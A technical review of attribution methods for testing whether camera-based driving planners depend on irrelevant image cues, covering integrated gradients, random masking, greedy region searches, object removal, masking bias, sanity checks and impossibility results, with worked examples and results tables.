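Driving planners and robot policies both learn by imitating recorded actions, and many use the same kinds of network. VECTOR-Drive, for example, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the vision-language model that often relied on the viewpoint shortcut in LIBERO. The robot results are therefore good evidence that a driving planner could learn to follow an irrelevant visual cue and still pass familiar tests, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

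In Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, the cue predicted the task perfectly during training. Road scenes are more varied, and common situations usually include exceptions, such as crossings without mailboxes. Rare situations may have none. For example, a training set might contain only five scenes with a police officer directing traffic, all of them at night.

Driving commands are also less specific than robot instructions. A robot's instruction names the target, so task scrubbing can shift the model's reliance from the image to the text. A driving command usually gives only a direction, while the pedestrian and the mailbox are both in the image. Making it harder to predict braking from the image could weaken the planner's response to both. A driving version of task scrubbing would need to focus on a known irrelevant factor, such as the city, or use extra information about what matters, such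 as where human drivers look.

Most of these robots have fewer cameras than a car, but one camera can better make up for the loss of another. A wrist camera gives a second, close view of the object the robot is handling. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0 to 67.3 per cent of trials. The views from a car's ring of cameras overlap only slightly, so most objects appear in just one image.

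A slow-moving arm can also correct itself late. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, although π0's attention did not follow moved objects, the model reached 42.5 per cent of those moved less than 20 centimetres and none of those moved more than 30 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues suggest that close-up visual feedback can refine a movement without redirecting it. A car at city speed needs several metres to stop, so it cannot wait for a close-up view of the hazard.

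Mistakes on the road also do far more harm, so a driving test has to detect much rarer failures. After scrubbing, SmolVLA-V1 took no shortcuts in 40 crossed trials with the cup and towel. That result is compatible with a true shortcut rate of about 7 per cent, which would be unacceptable in a car that has to stop at red lights.

A developer could run many more crossed tests in a simulator, for example by placing mailboxes on open roads and removing them from crossings, but would first have to suspect that the planner relies on the mailbox. Changing a robot's instruction separates the task from every visual cue in the scene at once. In driving, the tester has to change the image instead, and so needs to know which regions the plan might depend on.

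## How to find the image regions a trajectory depends on

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much the output appears to depend on it. A tester could use the resulting attribution map to find the mailbox even if nobody suspected it.

Most of these methods come from image classification, where the output to explain is the probability of a label. If covering part of a picture lowers the probability of "stop sign" from 0.9 to 0.2, that part mattered. A planner outputs waypoints instead, so researchers measure how far the plan moves when they alter the images:

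d(S) = ‖P(S) − ŷ‖

Here ŷ is the original plan and P(S) is the plan when only the regions in S are visible. If V is the set of all regions, then d(V) is 0. The value d(∅) is how far the plan moves when every camera is blank. The car's speed and navigation command stay the same, so the map shows only what the images contribute.

The distance does not indicate how the plan changed, so a plan that brakes too hard and one that does not brake at all can be equally far from the original. A tester who cares only about braking can instead measure how far along the road the last waypoint lies.

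A planner also has no neutral output. When the image is black, a classifier usually gives every label a low probability, but a planner still outputs a path. On an empty, straight road, that path may be almost the same as the one planned from the original image. In that case, hiding the road ahead barely changes the path, even if the planner would have braked for an obstacle there.

### Why attention weights are not attribution

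Attention weights, which many planners already compute, can be a misleading measure of how much a trajectory depends on each image region. A weight sets only how much of a feature enters one step of the calculation, and later steps can amplify or discard it. Suppose one region has a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If a later layer multiplies the first region's contribution by 0.01 and leaves the other unchanged, they contribute 0.009 and 0.1, so the region with the smaller weight contributes more.

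Information can also bypass the attention step, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that attention then gives an incomplete picture. In UniAD, the planner's attention weights apply to cells of the bird's-eye map, and a cell can combine features from two overlapping cameras, so a high weight on a cell does not identify a particular image region.

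In the robot experiments, π0.5's attention followed an object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. It can badly underestimate a cue's importance once the cue's effect has levelled off. Suppose a planner's braking is min(x, 1), where x is the brightness of the brake lights ahead. At x = 2, making the lights slightly brighter or dimmer doesn't change the braking, so the gradient is zero, even though the lights caused all of the braking.

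Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output as a single number, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the brake-light example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the brightness, 2, gives the lights a score of 1, which accounts for all of the braking.

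The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If F is the negative distance −d, the total is d(∅), the distance between the original plan and the plan from black images. A plain gradient at the original images provides no useful ranking, because d is at its minimum of zero there. Using gradients along the path avoids this problem.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires one gradient calculation, however many pixels the image has. To calculate gradients, the tester needs access to the model's internals.

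Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets certain reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They derive the method from different sets of requirements instead.

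Even a method with good mathematical properties can give a backup cue a score of zero. Suppose braking equals the stronger of two signals, max(x₁, x₂), with the brake lights at 3 and the shrinking gap at 1. The lights are the stronger signal all along the path from a black image to the actual one, so they get the full score of 3 and the gap gets 0. Yet if the lights failed, the gap would still produce braking of 1.

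*TuringPAI* (XPeng Foundation Model Team, 2026) applies integrated gradients to a planner that takes images from seven cameras and outputs 72 waypoints over six seconds. It compares attribution maps from two versions of the planner, one that passes on all its visual features and one that compresses them. In a left turn by day, both maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both highlight the traffic signal and the rear of the vehicle in front.

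The compressed version's maps tended to be more concentrated around such objects, but the share of simulated frames flagged for collisions barely changed, from 0.258 to 0.263 per cent. This fits the idea that narrow reliance can be harmless, although the team compared the maps only by eye and only in selected scenes.

### Random masking

RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image many times and records the output each time:

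score(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel, I is the image, Mᵢ is one of N random masks, and f is the output to explain. Multiplying the image by a mask (⊙) darkens the hidden parts. E[M] is the average mask value, which corrects for how often pixels stay visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that a pixel's score is the average output over all the masks that leave it visible, if one ignores the masks' soft edges.

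Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by keeping each cell of a coarse grid with a fixed probability, enlarging the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shifting it by a random amount. They avoid masking every pixel separately because that would create far too many possible masks, and because tiny scattered changes can have strange effects on a model.

For a planner, f can be −d. In an invented example, a car is following a braking car, and the planner's images contain four regions: the lead car's brake lights, its body, the lane markings and a shop sign. The body shows the gap shrinking, so it can serve as a backup for the lights. The table gives d in metres for different visible regions, and the shop sign doesn't affect it.

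| Visible parts of the lead car | Lane markings visible | Lane markings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and body | 0 | 1 |
| Lights only | 1 | 2 |
| Body only | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 7 | 8 |

If each region is visible in half the masks, independently of the others, the average distance is 1.0 metre over the masks that leave the lights visible, 1.5 for the body, 2.5 for the lane markings and 3.0 for the sign. The average over all masks is also 3.0, so RISE correctly scores the sign as irrelevant.

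A real test uses a random sample of masks, so the averages are noisy. With 4,000 masks, each region is visible in about 2,000. In the example, the distances have a standard deviation of about 2.7 metres across masks, so each average has a standard error of about 0.06 metres (2.7/√2000). That is precise enough to detect the effect of the lane markings, but not the effect of a region that moves the average by only a few centimetres.

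### Greedy region selection

EAGLE builds up a set of important regions one at a time. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, designed it for models that answer in text. It first cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then scores a set S by adding two terms:

F(S) = p(S) + (1 − p(V∖S))

Here p is the probability of the words being explained, and V∖S is everything except S. The score is high if S alone makes those words likely and removing S makes them unlikely. At each step, the search adds the region that raises F most.

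For a planner, the corresponding score is

F(S) = d(V∖S) − d(S)

In the example, the search starts with no regions selected, where F(∅) = 0 − 8 = −8. The plan moves by 2 metres when only the brake lights are hidden and by 2 metres when only they are visible, so selecting them gives F = 2 − 2 = 0, a gain of 8. The table shows the gain from each remaining region in each round.

| Region | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
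|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights | 8 (selected) | | | |
| Car body | 6 | 6 (selected) | | |
| Lane markings | 2 | 2 | 2 (selected) | |
| Shop sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (selected) |

A simpler test that hides one region at a time gives distances of 2, 1, 1 and 0. It ranks the car's body equal to the lane markings because the planner can still use the lights when the body is hidden. The search scores the body three times as high as the markings because it also tests hiding the body when the lights are hidden.

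Chen and colleagues calculate that EAGLE needs ½n² + ½n model runs to rank n regions, or 45,150 runs for 300 regions. In their tests on image captions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE took 436 seconds, compared with 63 for the gradient-based method iGOS++. But EAGLE used 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 97 for iGOS++, because it doesn't have to store the intermediate results needed to compute gradients.

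They also warn against judging a model's dependence on an image by comparing the full image with no image, because the probability can rise and then fall as regions are added. The same caution applies to tests that blank a planner's cameras.

### A coarse-to-fine search over six cameras

Running a planner on six images takes much longer than running a small classifier, so a full greedy search is slow. Yang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by ranking groups of neighbouring regions first. Their score for a set of regions is a weighted sum of the sufficiency and necessity measures defined earlier:

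F(S) = λ_suf · (−d(S)) + λ_nec · d(V∖S)

The method works as follows:

1. Run the planner on the six original images and save its plan.
2. Cut every image into superpixels and pool them in a single set, so that regions from different cameras compete directly.
3. Merge neighbouring superpixels into groups.
4. Starting with nothing selected, repeatedly add the group that raises F most, and record the order.
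5. Within each group, rank the superpixels in the same way, treating all earlier groups as already selected.
6. Give each superpixel its marginal gain, the amount by which it raised F when the search added it, and assign this score to its pixels.

Suppose the images contain 300 superpixels in 30 groups of 10. The coarse stage scores 465 candidate sets and the refinement stage scores 1,650, for a total of 2,115 instead of the 45,150 needed without grouping. The coarse stage fixes the order of the groups, so the refinement stage can process them all in parallel.

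The gains within a group add up to the group's gain, so refinement only divides a total that the coarse stage has already set. Over the whole map, the gains add up to (λ_suf + λ_nec) · d(∅). If blanking the cameras barely changes the plan for a frame, the total is therefore near zero, although individual regions can still have large positive and negative gains.

A greedy search can miss the best set, because the best pair of regions may not include the best single region. There is a guarantee for scores that are submodular, which means that adding a region never helps more when more regions are already selected. For a set A contained in a larger set B, and a region v outside both,

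F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

If F also starts at zero and never falls when the search adds a region, the greedy set's score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best score for any set of the same size. Yang and colleagues prove that grouping regions preserves these properties, but they do not assume that a score computed from a neural network has them.

Another reason not to rely on the guarantee is that a backup cue has diminishing returns for sufficiency but increasing returns for necessity. In the example, making the car's body visible brings the plan 5 metres closer to the original if nothing else is visible, but only 1 metre closer if the lights are already visible. Hiding the body moves the plan by 1 metre if the lights are visible, and by a further 5 metres if they are already hidden.

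When the two weights are equal, as in EAGLE, a region's gain is the same whether the search adds it first or last. With diminishing returns, the gain would also have to be the same at every point in between. The combined score can therefore be submodular only if each region's gain never depends on the others selected, and in that trivial case a greedy search always finds the best set. The four-region example is such a case because only two regions overlap and their effects cancel exactly. For real images, the evidence that the search works has to come from tests.

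### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests of an importance map's faithfulness. Deletion removes the regions from most to least important and plots how the output changes. If the map is faithful, the output should change quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts from a heavily altered image and restores the regions in the same order, so a large area is better.

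For a planner, the curve has to measure how close the plan stays to the original. The four-region example can use 1 − d/8, which is 1 for the original plan and 0 for the plan from blank images. Removing the lights, body, markings and sign in that order gives values of 1, 0.75, 0.125, 0 and 0, and an area under the curve of 0.34. Removing them in the reverse order gives an area of 0.78. For insertion, the area is 0.78 for the order found by the search and 0.34 for its reverse.

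Yang and colleagues compared three methods on 1,000 random nuScenes frames, using the same regions and the same way of hiding them. They tested three six-camera planners, UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD.

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
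| UniAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

On UniAD, the coarse-to-fine search matched EAGLE's deletion score in a fifth of the time, but its insertion score was closer to RISE's, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the other planners, both scores were closer to EAGLE's. The search therefore seems better at finding regions whose removal disrupts UniAD's plan than at finding a small set of regions that reproduces it.

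The comparison favours the two search methods because they choose regions by how little the plan changes when only those regions are visible and how much it changes when they are hidden. Insertion and deletion measure almost exactly the same things, and RISE optimises neither. The results show that the faster search keeps much of EAGLE's performance, but they are weaker evidence that its maps would do better than RISE's on a different kind of test. The results also depend on how the model reacts to the masking itself.

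Even the faster search takes 1,270 seconds per frame for UniAD, so processing the roughly 6,000 frames of the nuScenes validation set one after another would take 88 days. GenAD would take about 12 days. Testers can spread this work over many processors before a planner's release, but the method is too slow to monitor a moving car. Testers can also use its maps to compute summary statistics, such as how concentrated a planner's reliance is.

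### Removing whole objects

A superpixel may contain half a pedestrian and part of a wall, so testers often prefer to score whole objects. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared object rankings with pixel rankings on three small models that judged whether a car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. They ranked objects by covering each one in turn, and ranked pixels with integrated gradients and two other gradient methods.

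On a deletion test, where lower scores are better, the object rankings scored 30.9, 40.0 and 33.4 for the three models, compared with 32.0, 42.2 and 39.0 for integrated gradients. The researchers acknowledge that the test suits methods that work by covering parts of the image, as the one behind the object rankings does.

Image-editing software can now replace an object with plausible background instead of a grey box. In *What Do They See?* (July 2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues used this to test Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action driving model. They chose one crowded frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes, detected and outlined the objects, and removed them one at a time, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

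Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, so the researchers averaged several paths for each image before comparing them. With p̄ₜ as the average position at step t, they computed an average deviation (AD) and a final deviation (FD):

AD = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

FD = ‖p̄_T(edited) − p̄_T(original)‖

The table gives the means for six kinds of object.

| Object removed | Number | AD | FD |
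|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 1.89 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 1.45 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 1.42 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 1.40 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 1.32 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.98 m |

Larger objects tended to affect the path more, but traffic lights had a greater effect than cars despite their small size. Among the 119 lights whose colour software could identify, removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres. This difference would be expected if red lights cause the model to plan a stop.

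Other results are harder to justify. Fire hydrants had a high average influence, which may be a coincidence with only 17 examples, but a hydrant should rarely affect a plan. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

These rankings are unreliable, though. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only 39.7 per cent of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely depends on a single object, but random variation between runs could explain the same result unless a control with unedited images and different seeds rules that out.

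In 70.5 per cent of scenes, the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average. This does not by itself show strong reliance on one object, because the scenes had about 15 objects each, and the largest of 15 unevenly distributed scores will often be that far above the average by chance.

Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3 per cent of cases. Among the most influential objects, the size of the deviation was almost unrelated to the change in accuracy, so a large deviation did not mean that the object had been making the plan worse.

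The researchers also measured how much each removal changed the information that the model's language model passes to its path generator. About a third of the removals that changed the path's accuracy by more than the median amount changed this information by less than the median amount. A tester who checked only this information would have missed them.

In the test, the model received a single still image from the front camera and blank images from the others, so the results may not carry over to normal driving with all cameras working.

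Removing one object at a time can also miss backup cues, such as a second red light. A greedy search could remove objects in combination, but ranking 15 objects this way would take 120 edited images per scene instead of 15.

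## When an attribution map misleads

An attribution map estimates which input regions a plan depends on, and the estimate can be wrong. It can rank an irrelevant region first or give a score of zero to a region the plan depends on. Most experiments on these errors used image classifiers, so their numbers may not hold for planners, but the same errors can occur.

### Masks that look like something else

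If a tester blacks out the rear of the car ahead and the planner still brakes, the planner may have other evidence of the car, or it may be treating the black rectangle as an obstacle. It may also brake for a black rectangle over empty lane, and the attribution map will then mark the empty lane as important.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines this error in two image classifiers. One is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete grid of pixels. The other is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes each one as a token.

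When the researchers blacked out patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which suit a picture full of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. For the transformer, they deleted the tokens of the hidden patches, so no black pixels entered the model. The transformer kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing.

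The bias also made ResNet-50's attribution maps unreliable. The researchers used LIME, which hides random regions of an image and fits a weighted sum to the results, and filled the hidden regions with eight colours in turn. The top regions for any two colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen regions would. Hiding the top regions changed the predictions about equally fast whether the ranking came from ResNet-50, from another model or from chance, so a deletion test with such masks cannot distinguish a good map from a random one.

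Deleting tokens is a good remedy for planners that process images as tokens, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends it. The tester has to delete them before the first layer that mixes patches, because neighbouring tokens may afterwards contain information about the hidden object.

Retraining is another remedy. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, and it became much steadier. But a retrained planner may learn to use backup cues that the original ignores, in which case its attribution map would not describe the planner due for release.

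Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and train one linear layer to turn its output for a masked input into its prediction for the full input. On medical classifiers, this correction often matched or beat retraining. For a planner, it could hide real dependence on the masked region. If the planner stops braking whenever the lead car is hidden, the extra layer might learn to add some braking back.

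### What a fill-in leaves behind

Testers can also replace black pixels with something less conspicuous, but every fill-in changes the result in its own way.

| Fill-in | Weakness | Possible effect on a driving scene |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Changes little where the image is already close to average | A grey car on a grey road stays partly visible |
| Blur | Leaves coarse information in place | Brake lights remain as a red glow |
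| Random pixels | Add fine texture that was not there | The planner reacts to the texture |
| Mix of neighbouring pixels, plus noise | Cannot restore structure inside a large hole | Lane markings stop at the edge of the hole |
| Generated background | Can contain artefacts or invented objects | Another car appears where the first one stood |

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes problems with using average colour, random pixels and blur as replacements for removed pixels. *IBO* (2024) adds a variant that draws random pixels from the image's own range of brightness, which looks more realistic but can still introduce artefacts. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared a fixed colour, a noisy mix of neighbouring pixels and a generative network. The generated images showed artefacts when 90 per cent of the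 pixels were missing, so the researchers chose the noisy mix.

Integrated gradients has the same problem, because its baseline image is a kind of fill-in. The pixels of a black car hardly differ from a black baseline, so they score close to zero however strongly the plan depends on them. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that a baseline closer to the true counterfactual gives a tighter limit on the error, if the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly. For the black car, the true counterfactual is the same street without the car.

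A tester can estimate how much of an effect comes from the edit itself by making the same edit elsewhere. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses random masks as a reference for this reason. For a planner, the tester can hide several unimportant regions of the same size in the same camera's image and measure how far the plan moves.

When attribution relies on removing objects, the size of each edit matters. Panda and colleagues used inpainting to remove objects from street scenes. The most influential object in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second covered 13,932, and those ranked below fifth averaged under 5,000. Large objects may rank higher because they are often close to the car and deserve attention, or because removing them changes more of the picture. Edits of the same size on walls or sky would have helped to separate these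 explanations.

### Backup evidence that hides reliance

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that waits to turn left while two other cars approach. If a tester removes either one, the car still waits for the other. A test that removes one car at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, although together they are the whole reason for waiting.

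The paper's solution is to start with an empty road and add one object at a time. With P(∅) now standing for the plan on the empty road and P({i}) for the plan when only object i is present, the relevance of the object is

relevance of i = ‖P({i}) − P(∅)‖

averaged over the positions in a five-second plan. Each of the two approaching cars would make the turning car wait on its own, so both now count as relevant.

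Lusvarghi and colleagues applied this to Autoware, an open-source driving system, at a simulated T-junction. In one scene, a car turning across the junction shifted the plan by 6.1 metres on average. A car that stopped to give way did not shift the plan at all, although human annotators in earlier research had labelled it important. The lack of any shift may reflect good planning or too little caution, since the score measures only what the system does.

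Adding objects one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow vehicle. It overtakes if the next lane is clear but brakes if another car is there, an effect that doesn't show when that other car is added without the slow vehicle.

| Scene | Object | Removed from the full scene | Added to an empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Either approaching car | No change | The car waits |
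| Overtaking | Slow vehicle ahead | The car keeps its speed instead of braking | The car overtakes |
| Overtaking | Car in the next lane | The car overtakes instead of braking | No change |

The car in the next lane scores zero on the addition test, yet it determines whether overtaking is safe. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave such mutual influence to future work.

Their test also covered only vehicles at one junction without traffic lights, and it gave Autoware a list of exact object positions instead of images. The list has no entry for the mailbox, so the test would never reveal a planner that brakes for one. To test a camera planner, the tester would need to paint objects into a realistic picture of each street without traffic, which brings back the problem of strange images.

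Using both tests catches the failures in the table, but can miss some combinations of objects. For a scene with 15 objects, removing each one, adding each one and removing every pair takes 135 altered scenes. If the scene had three red signals, they would still appear irrelevant in the single and pair removal tests, because hiding any two leaves the third. The addition test would find them, unless the planner stops only when it detects at least two.

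### Maps that barely depend on the model

Some attribution methods produce much the same map whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A useful map should change in both tests.

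Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed the first test because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

With random weights, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird in the photograph. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the maps from before and after randomization had similar rankings. With the signs included, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found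 the same drop. A planner's map could therefore look convincing, or produce a plausible statistic from unsigned scores, while containing little information about the planner.

Researchers later questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a photograph of a single bird, by contrast, maps from very different models may all highlight the bird because there is little else to highlight.

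A method that passes the randomization test may still produce bad maps, because the test rules out only one fault. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps made of random noise score well, since new noise never resembles the old. Failing the test on a suitable task is still a good reason to distrust a method.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to object detectors, which are closer to a planner's perception. Random masking and greedy searches calculate their scores from the planner's outputs, so the scores should change when the planner's weights do. These methods could still fail the tests if their scores depend mostly on the size of the regions or how unusual the masks are.

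### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An attribution map is most valuable if it can reveal a shortcut the tester had not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted shortcuts by adding a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

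To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to new images and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They classified models above 85 per cent as shortcut models, and models below 10 per cent for every cue as normal. They then compared attribution maps using a similarity score. Two random images score well below 0.1, and values above 0.75 mean high similarity. The table shows the results for integrated gradients with the tag.

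| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of an image with the tag, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's map of an image with the tag, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Shortcut model's map against the normal model's, for images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

When the tag was in the input, the maps often highlighted it for the shortcut model, but they did much the same for a model that ignored the tag. For dogs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, so a tester could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag.

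On images without the tag, the two models' maps were only weakly similar. This difference would not help a tester much, because testers rarely have a sound copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag. The methods also did not consistently reveal when a model relied on background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. People who saw a shortcut model's attribution maps gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Those who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with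 a median of 2, had received a warning and a different kind of explanation, which scores the model's dependence on concepts chosen in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because a map could contain evidence of a shortcut without people noticing it.

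These results give reason to doubt that someone browsing attribution maps will discover a mailbox shortcut. The study tested only gradient-based attribution methods, and masking methods might do better. But any method can highlight a mailbox only in frames that contain one, so a tester would need maps from many streets and a count of how often each kind of object receives a high score.

### Limits that no tuning removes

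*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution scores cannot determine how a model responds to changes near a given input. As an invented example, suppose a planner's braking F(x) depends only on the brightness x of the brake lights, with x = 2 in the real image and x = 0 in the black baseline. Integrated gradients gives the lights a score of F(2) − F(0), which does not determine how braking changes when the brightness moves slightly away from 2.

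| Planner | Braking F(x) | Score for the lights | Braking when the lights dim from 2 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The smaller of x and 1 | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| B | x/2 | 1 | Falls from 1 to 0.9 |
| C | Distance between x and 1 | 0 | Falls from 1 to 0.8 |

Planners A and B have the same score but respond differently to dimmer lights. Planner C responds most strongly, even though its score is zero. It is a contrived example, but the score alone is not enough to rule out such a planner.

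The theorem requires several conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- The method is also linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.
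- The feature can vary continuously around its real value, and the baseline has values outside the range of changes in question.
- The model could be any member of a rich class that includes functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can be.

Under these conditions, any test that uses only the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the worst-case chance of finding no such behaviour in a model that lacks it. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

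Real networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP and three simpler methods all performed close to chance. This was a severe test because it scored single pixels in small images. Scoring whole regions of a street scene may give clearer results.

Despite the theorem, a tester can still measure a model's sensitivity directly by changing the input and rerunning the model. If a small change in a feature can change the output only by a limited amount, the tester can try random values within the feature's range and look for a large change in the output. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 model runs would detect sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. Checking whether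 a planner's plan changes when one particular mailbox is removed from one frame takes only two runs, if the planner doesn't use random sampling.

That answer applies only to the tested frame. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, without some assumption of stability, a counterfactual explanation is uninformative about a model that could be any continuous function. The proof uses the fact that a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points and do anything in between. Testers therefore need to vary the mailbox's position, the light and the street before drawing a general conclusion.

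*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. This is because equally good models can rely on different features. One training run might produce a planner that relies mainly on brake lights, and the next might produce one that relies mainly on the shrinking gap to the vehicle ahead.

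Averaging attribution maps over many models makes the ranking of cues stable but leaves equivalent cues tied. For a release decision, faithfulness to the planner being tested matters more than stability across planners, so the tester has to compute new maps after every retraining.

### Planners that vary between runs

A planner that samples its trajectories can output different plans for the same images, so part of any measured effect is chance. When Panda and colleagues ran their removal test on Alpamayo 1 with three random seeds, only 5.7 per cent of objects kept the same rank, and 34.1 per cent stayed within two places. They also ran the unchanged images with each seed but do not report a comparison of those plans, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much of each score was noise.

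The noise can be large even after averaging. Suppose the last waypoint varies with a standard deviation of σ in each direction, and the tester averages K sampled paths for each image. If the variation follows a bell curve, two such averages from the same image will on average lie

σ · √(π/K)

apart. With σ = 1 metre and K = 16, this is 0.44 metres. An object with no influence would therefore appear to move the plan by almost half a metre. The noise does not cancel out over many scenes, because a distance cannot be negative.

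To measure this noise, the tester runs the unchanged images many times with different seeds and calculates the distances between the averaged plans. Squared distances are easier to correct than distances. If removing an object does not alter the spread of the plans, then on average

measured distance² = true distance² + noise²

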